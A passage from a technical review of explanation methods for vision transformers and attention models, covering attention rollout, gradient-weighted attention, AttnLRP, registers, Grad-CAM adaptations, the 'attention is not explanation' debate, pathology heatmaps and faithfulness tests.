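Mₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

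Rₗ = Mₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

The class token's row of the final R becomes the heatmap. The multiplication sums the strengths of all routes from a patch to the class token, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

The table covers a network with two layers, two patches and a class token. Each cell shows the attention weight before and after averaging with the identity matrix.

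| | From class token | From patch 1 | From patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: class token | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Layer 1: patch 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| Layer 1: patch 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Layer 2: class token | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Rollout for class token | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Information from patch 2 can reach the class token by three routes. It can enter the class token in layer 1 (0.6×0.1), pass through patch 1's token (0.3×0.4), or stay in its own token until layer 2 (0.1×1). The three products add up to 0.28, which is patch 2's rollout weight. Patch 1 is three times as bright as patch 2 in a map of the last layer's weights, but rollout makes patch 2 slightly brighter than patch 1 because much of the content in patch 1's token came from patch 2.

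Like the last layer's map, rollout is class-agnostic. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on text rather than images. They trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with importance was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's attention. The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where they compared the maps with gradients on 100 examples and found correlations of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's attention. They caution that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

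### What the weights and rollout leave out

Neither map uses the values, which attention passes on. A patch with a large weight may therefore contribute little to the class score or even lower it, as with attention pooling.

Averaging hides differences between heads. If one head gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each patch. Some heads also matter more than others. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) reports that in translation models, a few specialised heads contribute most to the output and many of the rest can be removed.

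Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, run rollout separately for each head. They multiply the matrices of the first head in every layer, then those of the second head, and so on. They keep only the values well above the average in each result, then combine the heads. This stops weak heads from diluting strong ones, but matching heads by number across layers is arbitrary. Each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads, so the first head in one layer has no special connection to the first head in the next.

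The feed-forward networks are missing from both maps too, although they can strengthen, cancel or reverse what attention has just added to a token.

Rollout also assumes that the skip connection and the attention output contribute equally. Their actual shares depend on the sizes of the two lists of numbers that the layer adds, and these sizes vary between layers and tokens. Using different shares can change which patch looks most important. If the skip connection supplied 90% in the example, rollout would give patch 1 a value of 0.07 and patch 2 a value of 0.04, so patch 1 would be brighter again.

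Another criticism, made by Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) in *FocusViT*, is that the repeated multiplication makes the attributions vanish or smooths them out too much. In Abnar and Zuidema's version, every row still adds up to one after each layer, so the total can't vanish. But each multiplication averages rows of the previous result, which can remove the contrast between patches.

### Gradient-weighted attention

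Multiplying attention weights by gradients makes the map class-specific and adds some of what the weights omit, because the gradients reflect the patches' values and how the rest of the network uses them. Suppose the class token gives three patches weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the gradients of the class score with respect to these weights are 1, 4 and 7. The products are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.7, so patch 2 contributes most even though patch 1 gets most of the attention. Another class would have different gradients and therefore a different map.

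Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with relevance scores, which they computed by passing the class score backwards through the network. A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves:

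Gₗ = average over heads of max(0, Wₗ × ∂S/∂Wₗ)

Rₗ = Rₗ₋₁ + Gₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

The first line multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The heatmap is again the class token's row of the final R.

If everything after the last attention layer were linear, that layer's products would be exact contributions, as in the example. In a real transformer, the gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so saturation can make this method's maps misleading, as it can with Grad-CAM. Setting negative products to zero before averaging the heads also hides cases where heads have opposing effects, just as applying ReLU to each channel separately does for channels.

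The update rule is less like rollout than it appears. For two layers, it gives

R = I + G₁ + G₂ + G₂G₁

Only the last term represents information that passes through both layers' attention. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients usually makes the attention terms small, and the product of two such terms is even smaller. The map is then close to a sum of the class token's rows from all layers and shows little of how patches mixed along the way.

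FocusViT simply adds the layers together. Ali and colleagues give more weight to heads with large gradients and leave out early layers, which they consider noisy. They define the gradient as that of the training loss, but elsewhere they refer to class scores. This matters because evidence for the correct class lowers the loss. Their formula keeps only positive products with the gradient, so using the loss gradient would keep the evidence against the class.

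Eggen and colleagues combine gradient-weighted attention with Shapley values, which assign credit to each patch by averaging the effect of adding it to every possible group of other patches. In the simplest of their three versions, a group's value is the sum of its patches' gradient-weighted attention from the class token. Adding a patch then changes every group's value by the same amount, so the patch's Shapley value equals its original gradient-weighted attention. Computing Shapley values can change the map only if a group's value depends on how its patches interact.

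*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Sula, 2026) adjusts the attention weights using features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from each token. This improved scores on a pixel-removal test by 1.8% to 10.8%, which suggests that gradient-weighted attention misses some information about the tokens' content.

### AttnLRP

Relevance methods account for the parts of the network that attention maps leave out. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the copyright tag in horse pictures, passes the class score backwards through every layer. Its main principle is conservation, which requires the relevance in each layer to add up to the class score (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025).

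Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies two quantities that depend on the picture. Suppose an attention weight of 0.3 is multiplied by a value of 4, and the result, 1.2, has a relevance of 1.2. If either factor were zero, the result would be zero, so a simple rule would assign the full 1.2 to each and double the total relevance to 2.4. Chefer and colleagues prove that the usual rule has this effect, and their 2020 method rescales the relevance to correct it.

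AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) gives each factor half the relevance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The attention weight's half passes back through softmax, which the method approximates as linear near its current input, and then splits equally between the query and the key. The explanation can therefore include both the features that made the class token attend to a patch and those it took from the patch. AttnLRP is class-specific because it starts from the score of a chosen class.

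A map can conserve relevance and still be wrong. If a skip connection supplies 101 and attention supplies −100, the result is 1. Dividing a relevance of 1 between them in proportion gives 101 and −100, which sum to 1 but greatly exaggerate both. Chefer and colleagues use a similar example to justify their rescaling. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier relevance methods for transformers also neglect positional information.

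AttnLRP needs a separate rule for each operation in the network, which limits the networks it works on. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to only one of the seven transformers they tested, ViT-B/16, because the published software had no specific rules for attention in the other designs.

### Background patches that attract attention

In many vision transformers, attention maps have bright spots on empty background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to tokens with an unusually high norm, meaning that they contain large numbers. They concluded that the networks use these background tokens for internal computations.

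*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the evidence for this. In DINOv2, a network trained without labels, high-norm tokens tended to appear where a patch closely resembled its neighbours. These tokens were worse than others for reconstructing the image, but better in a test of information about the whole image. The maps of its predecessor, DINO, had no such extreme values and concentrated on the main objects.

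A bright spot on the sky may therefore correctly show where the class token got its information and still mislead the viewer, because the token at that position may carry information about the whole picture while the pixels beneath it contribute almost nothing. Covering the patch and rerunning the network would test this. Chefer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text, where rollout mostly highlighted a token that only marks the end of a passage. Ali and colleagues warn that high-norm tokens can dominate gradient-based maps too.

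Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by training networks with extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. The registers took over the role of the high-norm background tokens, and the attention maps became smoother.

A smoother map isn't necessarily more complete. Registers have no position in the picture, so a heatmap leaves them out. If the class token gave 60% of its attention to registers, the map would show only the remaining 40%, and normalisation would hide the loss. The registers' information came from patches in earlier layers, but the last layer's attention weights can't show which patches.

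*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create high-norm tokens and edits their activations in an existing network to imitate registers without retraining it. The resulting attention maps describe the edited network, so anyone using them to explain the original should first check that the two networks make the same predictions.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the problem across different designs and treats the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each network as outliers. The research on DINOv2 used a fixed cutoff of 150, which might miss outliers in a network whose tokens all have smaller norms. However, a 2% cutoff labels some tokens as outliers in every network, about four of 196 patches, even if none of them is unusual. The number of outliers therefore can't show whether a network needs registers, and one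 has to examine how they differ from other tokens.

### Giving Grad-CAM a grid

To apply Grad-CAM to ViT-B/16, one can remove the class token and put the 196 patch tokens back in their 14×14 grid, treating each token's 768 numbers as 768 channels. The rest of the calculation is the same as in a convolutional network. However, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that there is no single obvious place to take the tokens from.

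Grad-CAM produces a blank map when applied to the last layer's output, although that seems the natural choice. The classifier uses only the class token, so changing a patch token at this point has no effect on the class score, and the score's gradient with respect to that token is zero. The same is true everywhere after the last self-attention step, because the feed-forward network that follows processes each token separately. Patch tokens affect the score only earlier, when self-attention passes information from them to the class token.

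One solution is to apply Grad-CAM to the patch tokens just before the last self-attention operation. Nishankar and colleagues do this for ViT-B/16, following the standard procedure in pytorch-grad-cam, a popular software package. Chefer and colleagues instead apply Grad-CAM to the last layer's attention weights. They treat each head as a channel whose activations are the class token's attention to the patches.

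Both solutions can produce the averaging error that Draelos and Carin found in convolutional networks. The table continues the example with three patches, assuming one head, fixed attention weights and a linear classifier. The rate is how fast the class score rises with the attention weight.

| | Attention weight | Rate | Contribution to score | Grad-CAM on attention weights | Grad-CAM on patch tokens |
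|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.33 |
| Patch 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Patch 3 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.33 |

Each rate is the gradient with respect to one attention weight. Grad-CAM multiplies every attention weight by the average rate, 4, so the map has the same pattern as the raw attention and peaks at patch 1. If the average rate were negative, ReLU would make the whole map blank, even if one patch strongly supported the class.

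Each patch token's gradient is proportional to its attention weight. Averaging replaces the three weights with their mean, one third, and the map peaks at patch 3, which received little attention from the class token. Taking a Grad-CAM map before a spatial gate causes the same error. Multiplying gradients and activations without averaging, as HiResCAM does, gives the correct contributions in both cases. A real transformer has more heads and nonlinear steps, so neither map has to be this wrong, but the method doesn't prevent errors this large.

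A third option is to weight the channels of the patch tokens by the class token's gradient. In the last layer, this gives a map that isn't blank, but it is worse as an explanation because the final patch tokens, like the dead zone in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment, can't affect the class score. The map shows only which patch tokens resemble what the classifier responds to in the class token.

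These differences also affect comparisons between methods. Chefer and colleagues compared their own method with Grad-CAM applied to attention weights, which they describe as the best way they found to apply Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues point out that such a comparison tests only one adaptation of Grad-CAM.

### An audit of 175 papers

Wall and colleagues used a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which a ViT-B/16 classified correctly, to show how much the choices matter. They computed maps from six places in every layer, with two ways of weighting the channels, for a total of 144 combinations for one picture and one class. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. A researcher could therefore choose the most convincing map without readers being able to tell.

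To examine how researchers report their choices, they then searched two conference archives and the journal *IEEE Access* in April 2026 and found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a vision transformer.

| What the paper relied on | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only work on Grad-CAM for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Its own justification, or an earlier adaptation it explicitly used | 26 | 15% |
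| An earlier adaptation, without stating whether it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

The 26 papers in the second row contained 13 distinct methods. Several of the descriptions omitted where in the network the features came from, what happened to the class token, or whether the heads were averaged before or after multiplying by gradients. Wall and colleagues recommend reporting all of this, along with the layer, the score the gradients start from, and how the tokens are arranged into a grid.

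Most of the papers (135) used the heatmaps only as illustrations. The other 40 used them for measurements or as part of a larger system, so an unstated choice can change their results as well as the heatmaps.

The audit measures reporting rather than correctness, so a paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM may still have used a sensible version. Wall and colleagues also counted a wide range of designs as vision transformers, including some for which Grad-CAM needs much less adaptation than it does for ViT-B/16.

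### Transformers that keep a spatial grid

Swin Transformer, one of these designs, computes self-attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. It also merges neighbouring tokens at several points, so its grid shrinks much like that of a convolutional network. For a 224×224-pixel image, the final grid has 7×7 cells. Swin averages these cells, rather than using a class token, and passes the result to one linear layer.

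This solves the problem of missing gradients, because every final cell affects the class score. It also removes the averaging error. After the last normalisation step, Swin ends in the same way as the convolutional networks for which Grad-CAM matches class activation mapping, so the map before ReLU shows exactly what each cell contributes, apart from the bias. A plain vision transformer has the same advantage if it averages its final patch tokens and applies a linear layer directly, and its 14×14 grid is finer than Swin's.

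The other transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested also end in a spatial grid. They have no class token, so rollout in its usual form, which displays the class token's row, isn't defined for them. For these networks, Grad-CAM is easier to apply than an attention map.

The exact result for Swin still applies to cells, not to the pixels beneath them. In the standard version, the last layers' window covers the whole 7×7 grid, so any cell can contain information from anywhere in the picture. EfficientViT also has a 7×7 grid, but uses a form of attention without softmax that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues found that its Grad-CAM maps often peaked away from the object, which they attribute to attention spreading information across all the cells. A peak on the background may then mark a cell that raised the score using information from the object.

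## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Simple arithmetic shows that an attention weight can differ from what a word or image patch contributes to the output, but not how often the difference matters in trained networks. Researchers in language processing began to debate that question in 2019. Their networks processed film reviews and hospital records rather than pictures, but they pooled words much as pathology networks pool image patches.

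### Jain and Wallace's two tests

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks with three parts. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, an attention layer averages these lists using softmax weights, and a final layer makes the prediction from the average. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so a word's numbers can also carry information from other words. For comparison, they used a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

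In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, holding the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A range in the table means that τ differed between the two classes.

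| Task | τ with BiLSTM | τ with words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts: baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital discharge summaries: diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing one word at a time and measuring the change in the output gave similarly weak agreement with attention. A long list of unimportant words could lower τ for any two measures, but gradients and word removal agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, with τ higher by more than 0.2 on average. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found the same pattern in medical records, with modest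 agreement for a BiLSTM and better agreement for a simple encoder.

To test different weights, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and the encoded words fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the weights they found differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 in both cases.

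Diabetes was an exception. A few words in a discharge summary strongly indicate the disease, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

Alternative attention weights are usually easy to find because many different weightings of the same numbers give the same average. Suppose three words provide evidence of 2, 1 and 0 for a class. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a score of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, although the two maps highlight entirely different words. The alternative shows that the network could have reached the same output with its attention elsewhere, so the original map can't show that the highlighted words were necessary. It doesn't prove that the original map misdescribes the calculation.

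### Removing the attended words

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights show which of the attention layer's inputs matter to the classifier after it. To remove an input, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and reran the classifier.

Some of their networks attended to whole sentences. Removing the most attended sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, but the effect was often small. On the four datasets, in only 8% to 12% of texts did the predicted class change when the most attended sentence was removed but not when a random one was. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it. This surprised the researchers because these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

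Serrano and Smith also removed inputs in ranked order until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared ranking inputs by attention weight with ranking them by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, as gradient-weighted attention maps for vision transformers do, often worked slightly better still. The test somewhat favours gradients because they, unlike attention weights, were specific to the predicted class, and removals stopped when the prediction changed from that class.

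The encoder made a large difference. With recurrent encoders, the researchers often had to remove a large share of the words before the prediction changed. They needed fewer removals with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, and far fewer with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's results are consistent with this, which suggests that much of the problem arises before the attention layer. Once an encoder has spread an important word's information over the whole text, the weight at that word's position is a poor measure of the word's importance.

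### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's test of agreement convincing but rejected the test with altered weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights imposed from outside may be ones that no trained network would produce. The search for altered weights also had too much freedom. It started afresh for each film review and could adjust one weight per word, 179 on average, to reproduce a single output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests and applied them to BiLSTM networks.

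"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention by comparing the F1 scores of ordinary networks with those of networks that gave every word the same weight. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on two sets of news texts. The paper dropped the news texts from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same objection applies to convolutional networks with CBAM, whose spatial gate barely improved accuracy.

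They then trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary from this alone. On a set of short film-review sentences, the weights were fairly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights for these patients less remarkable. This variation is also a reason for caution about attention maps, because if equally good networks attend to different words, a map may describe one network correctly and still be a poor guide to which words matter for the task.

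Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the learned attention weights contained useful information by transferring them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
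| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights aren't arbitrary, since they helped the simpler network more than the weights that network learned itself. However, this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words.

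The weights in the table's last row come from the fourth test, which replaced the search for altered weights with the training of a whole second network. Its loss was

loss = difference in output − λ × difference in attention

where λ controls how strongly training pushes the two networks' attention apart. The second network has to use the same parameters for every text, so it can't choose arbitrary weights for each one. It still succeeded to a large extent. On film reviews, its attention differed from the original network's by 0.615 on average, on a scale where the maximum is 0.693, while its output probabilities differed by only 0.022. Its F1 score was 0.905. But its weights were of little use to the simpler network, and on both sets of film-review texts they were worse than giving every word the same weight.

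Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that alternative attention exists, but that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to find. Whether it can be found also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports unsuccessful attempts to train networks with alternative attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

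The two sides disagreed less about the results than about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that, by this standard, it is a problem that very different weights can give the same output. But they argued that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the alternatives don't matter, but then people have to judge whether it is plausible, and neither paper tested that.

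Even on the stricter standard, the second network's different attention doesn't prove that the first network's map is wrong, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Gradients and removal tests on the same network give more direct evidence against attention as an explanation, and the reply did not refute that evidence.

### Weights that carry the answer

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, identified another way attention can mislead. Later layers can learn from the pattern of the weights, although people usually assume that the weights only select information. In an extreme case, a network could put all its attention on the first word of every positive review and on the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then classify the reviews accurately just by checking which end of the text was highlighted, and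 the attention map would be meaningless.

The researchers designed an experiment to show that this can happen. They added four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review and allowed the network to attend only to these tokens and the first five words. The attention layer computed its weights using information from the whole review. The added tokens were the same in every review, so they contained no information about whether it was positive. Yet the network put 68% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on "B", "C" and "D" combined in negative ones. With a more complex network after the attention layer, the added tokens received 17% of the attention in positive reviews and 85% in negative ones.

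The first five words of a review seldom reveal the verdict, so training strongly favored using the added tokens. The experiment shows that attention weights can encode the answer, but not that they often do so in ordinary networks. The BiLSTM's weights may also have passed information about the answer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler network, because the BiLSTM had read the whole text before computing them.

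Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to training the attention layer and the later layers together, which allows the attention weights to carry information about the answer that the later layers learn to read. In one remedy, they first train the later layers with random attention weights, which contain no such information. They then freeze these layers and train only the attention layer. Their other remedy gives some training examples more influence, so that the attention weights no longer predict the label. Both remedies improved explanations in their tests.

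In an image network, the same effect could make sky patches bright in every picture of a boat and ground patches bright in every picture of a horse, even if the network had recognised both from the objects themselves. The pattern of attention would then carry the information, whereas in the high-norm background tokens of vision transformers, the tokens' content carries it. Attention can encode less information this way if each patch's score depends only on that patch, as in the pooling method that Ilse and colleagues introduced for tissue images.

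### Image sets with known answers

The experiments on text suggest that attention should be more reliable in a network that processes image patches separately and pools them once than in one that mixes them first, as a vision transformer does. But the figures can't be applied directly to image networks, because most come from recurrent networks with one set of attention weights per text. Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention with several heads may behave differently.

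Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, used artificial data to test networks that process each item separately and combine the results by attention pooling. Each example was a set of 250 items with a single label, and a simple rule determined which items mattered. In one version, the items were small images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained each of their five most accurate network configurations 100 times from different random starts. They scored each network's attention by the chance that a random important item received more weight than a random unimportant one. Guessing would give 0.5, and they considered attention poor below 0.65.

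| Question about the set of digits | Average separation | Single networks with poor attention | Groups of 20 networks with poor attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a 3? | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Does it contain both a 3 and a 9? | 0.69 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Does it contain a 3 or a 9, but not both? | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% |

Attention was usually informative, but a network's accuracy was a poor indicator of when it wasn't. For one configuration on the either-but-not-both question, separation scores differed by as much as 0.83 among the most accurate tenth of the networks. At least one of these networks must therefore have scored 0.17 or less, so its map was close to inverted, with the important digits mostly darker than the others.

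The last column shows the results of averaging the attention of 20 networks with different configurations. Averaging reduced the share with poor attention in all nine combinations of question and data tested, though not always to zero. In the hardest version, where the items were lists of four random numbers and the label depended on two kinds of item occurring together, the share fell from 69.3% to 15.3%. However, the averaged map describes a group of networks, so it can't explain the decision of any one of them.

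These tests compare attention with the rule that generated the labels, not with what each network used. In the simplest task, about half of the 250 items were important, so a network could have answered correctly from a few of them. A map that highlighted only those few would score poorly despite being faithful to the network. The failures matter most to people who use attention to discover which cells or tissue regions are linked to a disease, because they need the map to match the rule.

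### Attention heatmaps in pathology

In pathology, where a microscope slide is divided into thousands of patches, developers often present the patches with the highest attention weights as the evidence for a network's classification. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that the weights are trained for correct classification, not for identifying evidence. *Beyond attention* (Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) combines each patch's attention weight with a separate prediction score in maps of prostate cancer slides, to show whether a highlighted region counts for or against the class.

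In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) compared attention with Grad-CAM in a network that detects the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes. They multiplied each patch's features by its attention weight and then applied Grad-CAM. If the final classifier is linear, the result is each patch's exact contribution, as with a map taken after a spatial gate. They also converted these values into a tumour probability for each patch.

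The researchers show heatmaps of regions from five slides. In the slides without tumours, the attention maps had strong highlights that could be mistaken for cancer, while the Grad-CAM maps correctly marked most of these areas as negative. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers displayed the maps. They applied min–max normalisation to the attention weights, so even a healthy slide had a patch at full brightness. They also removed patches with probabilities near 0.5 from the Grad-CAM maps, which made them look cleaner. The comparison illustrates why an attention map isn't a tumour map, but five examples can't show how often the two differ.

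Larger comparisons show that the network's design affects how well attention locates tumours. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attention picked out the annotated tumour patches in slides from the same dataset, using the area under the precision–recall curve. Ordinary attention pooling scored 93.2 out of 100. TransMIL, in which the patches exchange information through self-attention, scored 28.2, although it was slightly better at classifying whole slides. This fits the findings on text encoders. However, the score measures localization, so TransMIL's low result doesn't prove that its attention misrepresents its calculation.

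Chraki and colleagues also changed how the network learns its attention. Their network computes two sets of weights for the same patches and passes both results to the same classifier. The first set has to produce the correct class. The second has to stay close to the first while weakening the evidence for that class, so it should shift weight to patches that count against the class. The table shows how well several methods identified the evidence in sets of digits, where the class depended on whether the set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither.

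| Method | Supporting evidence | Average for supporting and opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Feeding each digit alone to the ordinary network | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Two sets of attention weights | 86.8 | 89.7 |

Ordinary attention identified supporting digits as well as the new method did. It did badly on opposing evidence because the researchers had to treat low attention as opposition, when low attention may only mean that a digit was irrelevant. Feeding the digits to the ordinary network one at a time came within two points of the new method without any retraining. The new method had a clearer advantage, 84.6 against 78.5, when the label depended on whether two consecutive digits occurred in the same set, because testing each digit alone can't measure what it contributes in combination.

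The researchers also removed patches from breast cancer slides, starting with those ranked as most important. Confidence fell steadily in the new network but not in the ordinary one. The comparison isn't entirely even, because for the new network they ranked patches by the difference between its two sets of weights, and for the ordinary one by plain attention.

In *ReaMIL*, Jung, Choi and Kim (2026) examined how many patches a network needs. They added a component that selects patches and trained the network to be confident when given only those patches. On lung cancer slides with about 6,000 patches each, the network reached 90% confidence in the correct class after an average of 8.2 patches. The average was 16.0 for breast cancer and 7.2 for prostate cancer.

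These results show that researchers can build an accurate network whose decisions rest on a few patches that a pathologist could inspect. They don't show that ordinary networks decide from so few patches, or that the top eight patches in an attention map are enough, because the component, not the attention weights, ranked the patches, and training explicitly rewarded small selections. When the researchers left out individual parts of this training, the component selected between 85% and 92% of the patches. Training also penalised confidence in the correct class when the network saw only the rejected patches, so its low confidence there doesn't show that they contained no signs of cancer.

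### The case for attention maps

An attention map displays numbers that the network used while processing the image. Eggen and colleagues argue that an explanation should draw on mechanisms known to be central to the network, a property they call architectural faithfulness. They accept, however, that attention weights alone don't determine the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly regard the weights as a partial view of the network's inner workings. On this view, it is accurate to caption a map as showing where the network directed its attention, but misleading to present it as showing why the network chose the class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using attention for quick visual inspection, then confirming the results with finer-grained methods or expert annotations. Expert annotations can confirm that a highlighted region contains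 disease, but not that the network used the region.

Some designs link attention much more closely to the output. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, use attention to select a slide's top patches and base the final prediction only on those. The prediction is a weighted sum of scores for features that pathologists recognise, so one can trace each feature's contribution. On the lymph node slides, 87.1% of the 20 most attended patches lay within the tumour.

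Additive multiple instance learning makes the link exact for every patch. An ordinary network combines the patches before it classifies them, while the additive version classifies each patch before combining them. If aₖ is a patch's attention weight, hₖ its features and C the classifier, the two scores are

ordinary: S = C(Σₖ aₖhₖ)

additive: S = Σₖ C(aₖhₖ)

In the additive version, C(aₖhₖ) is exactly what patch k adds to the score, even if C is a nonlinear network. It can be negative, so a heatmap can show evidence against the class. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) converts these values to a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 counts against the class. *SI-MIL* (2023) uses an additive design in one of its two branches. The heatmap has to display C(aₖhₖ), not the attention weight alone. With softmax attention, removing one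 patch still changes the contributions of the others.

The additive form limits how the network can combine patches, which can reduce accuracy. In Chraki and colleagues' test with consecutive digits, the additive network scored 81.0 for classification and the ordinary one scored 85.7. The additive network's exact contributions also matched the supporting digits less well (66.7) than ordinary attention did (76.9). The weaker match doesn't make the contributions less faithful, because they show what the additive network used, and that network had learned the rule less well.

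## How faithfulness is tested, and where the tests mislead

A trained network doesn't record which image regions determined its output, so researchers usually have no known answer to check a heatmap against. Instead, they can alter the network or the image and see how the heatmap or the output changes, compare the heatmap with an annotated object, or construct a case where they do know the answer. Each of these tests measures something narrower than faithfulness, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

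### Randomising the network

A heatmap that explains a network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, working from the layer that computes the class scores back to the first, and compared the map with the original after each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

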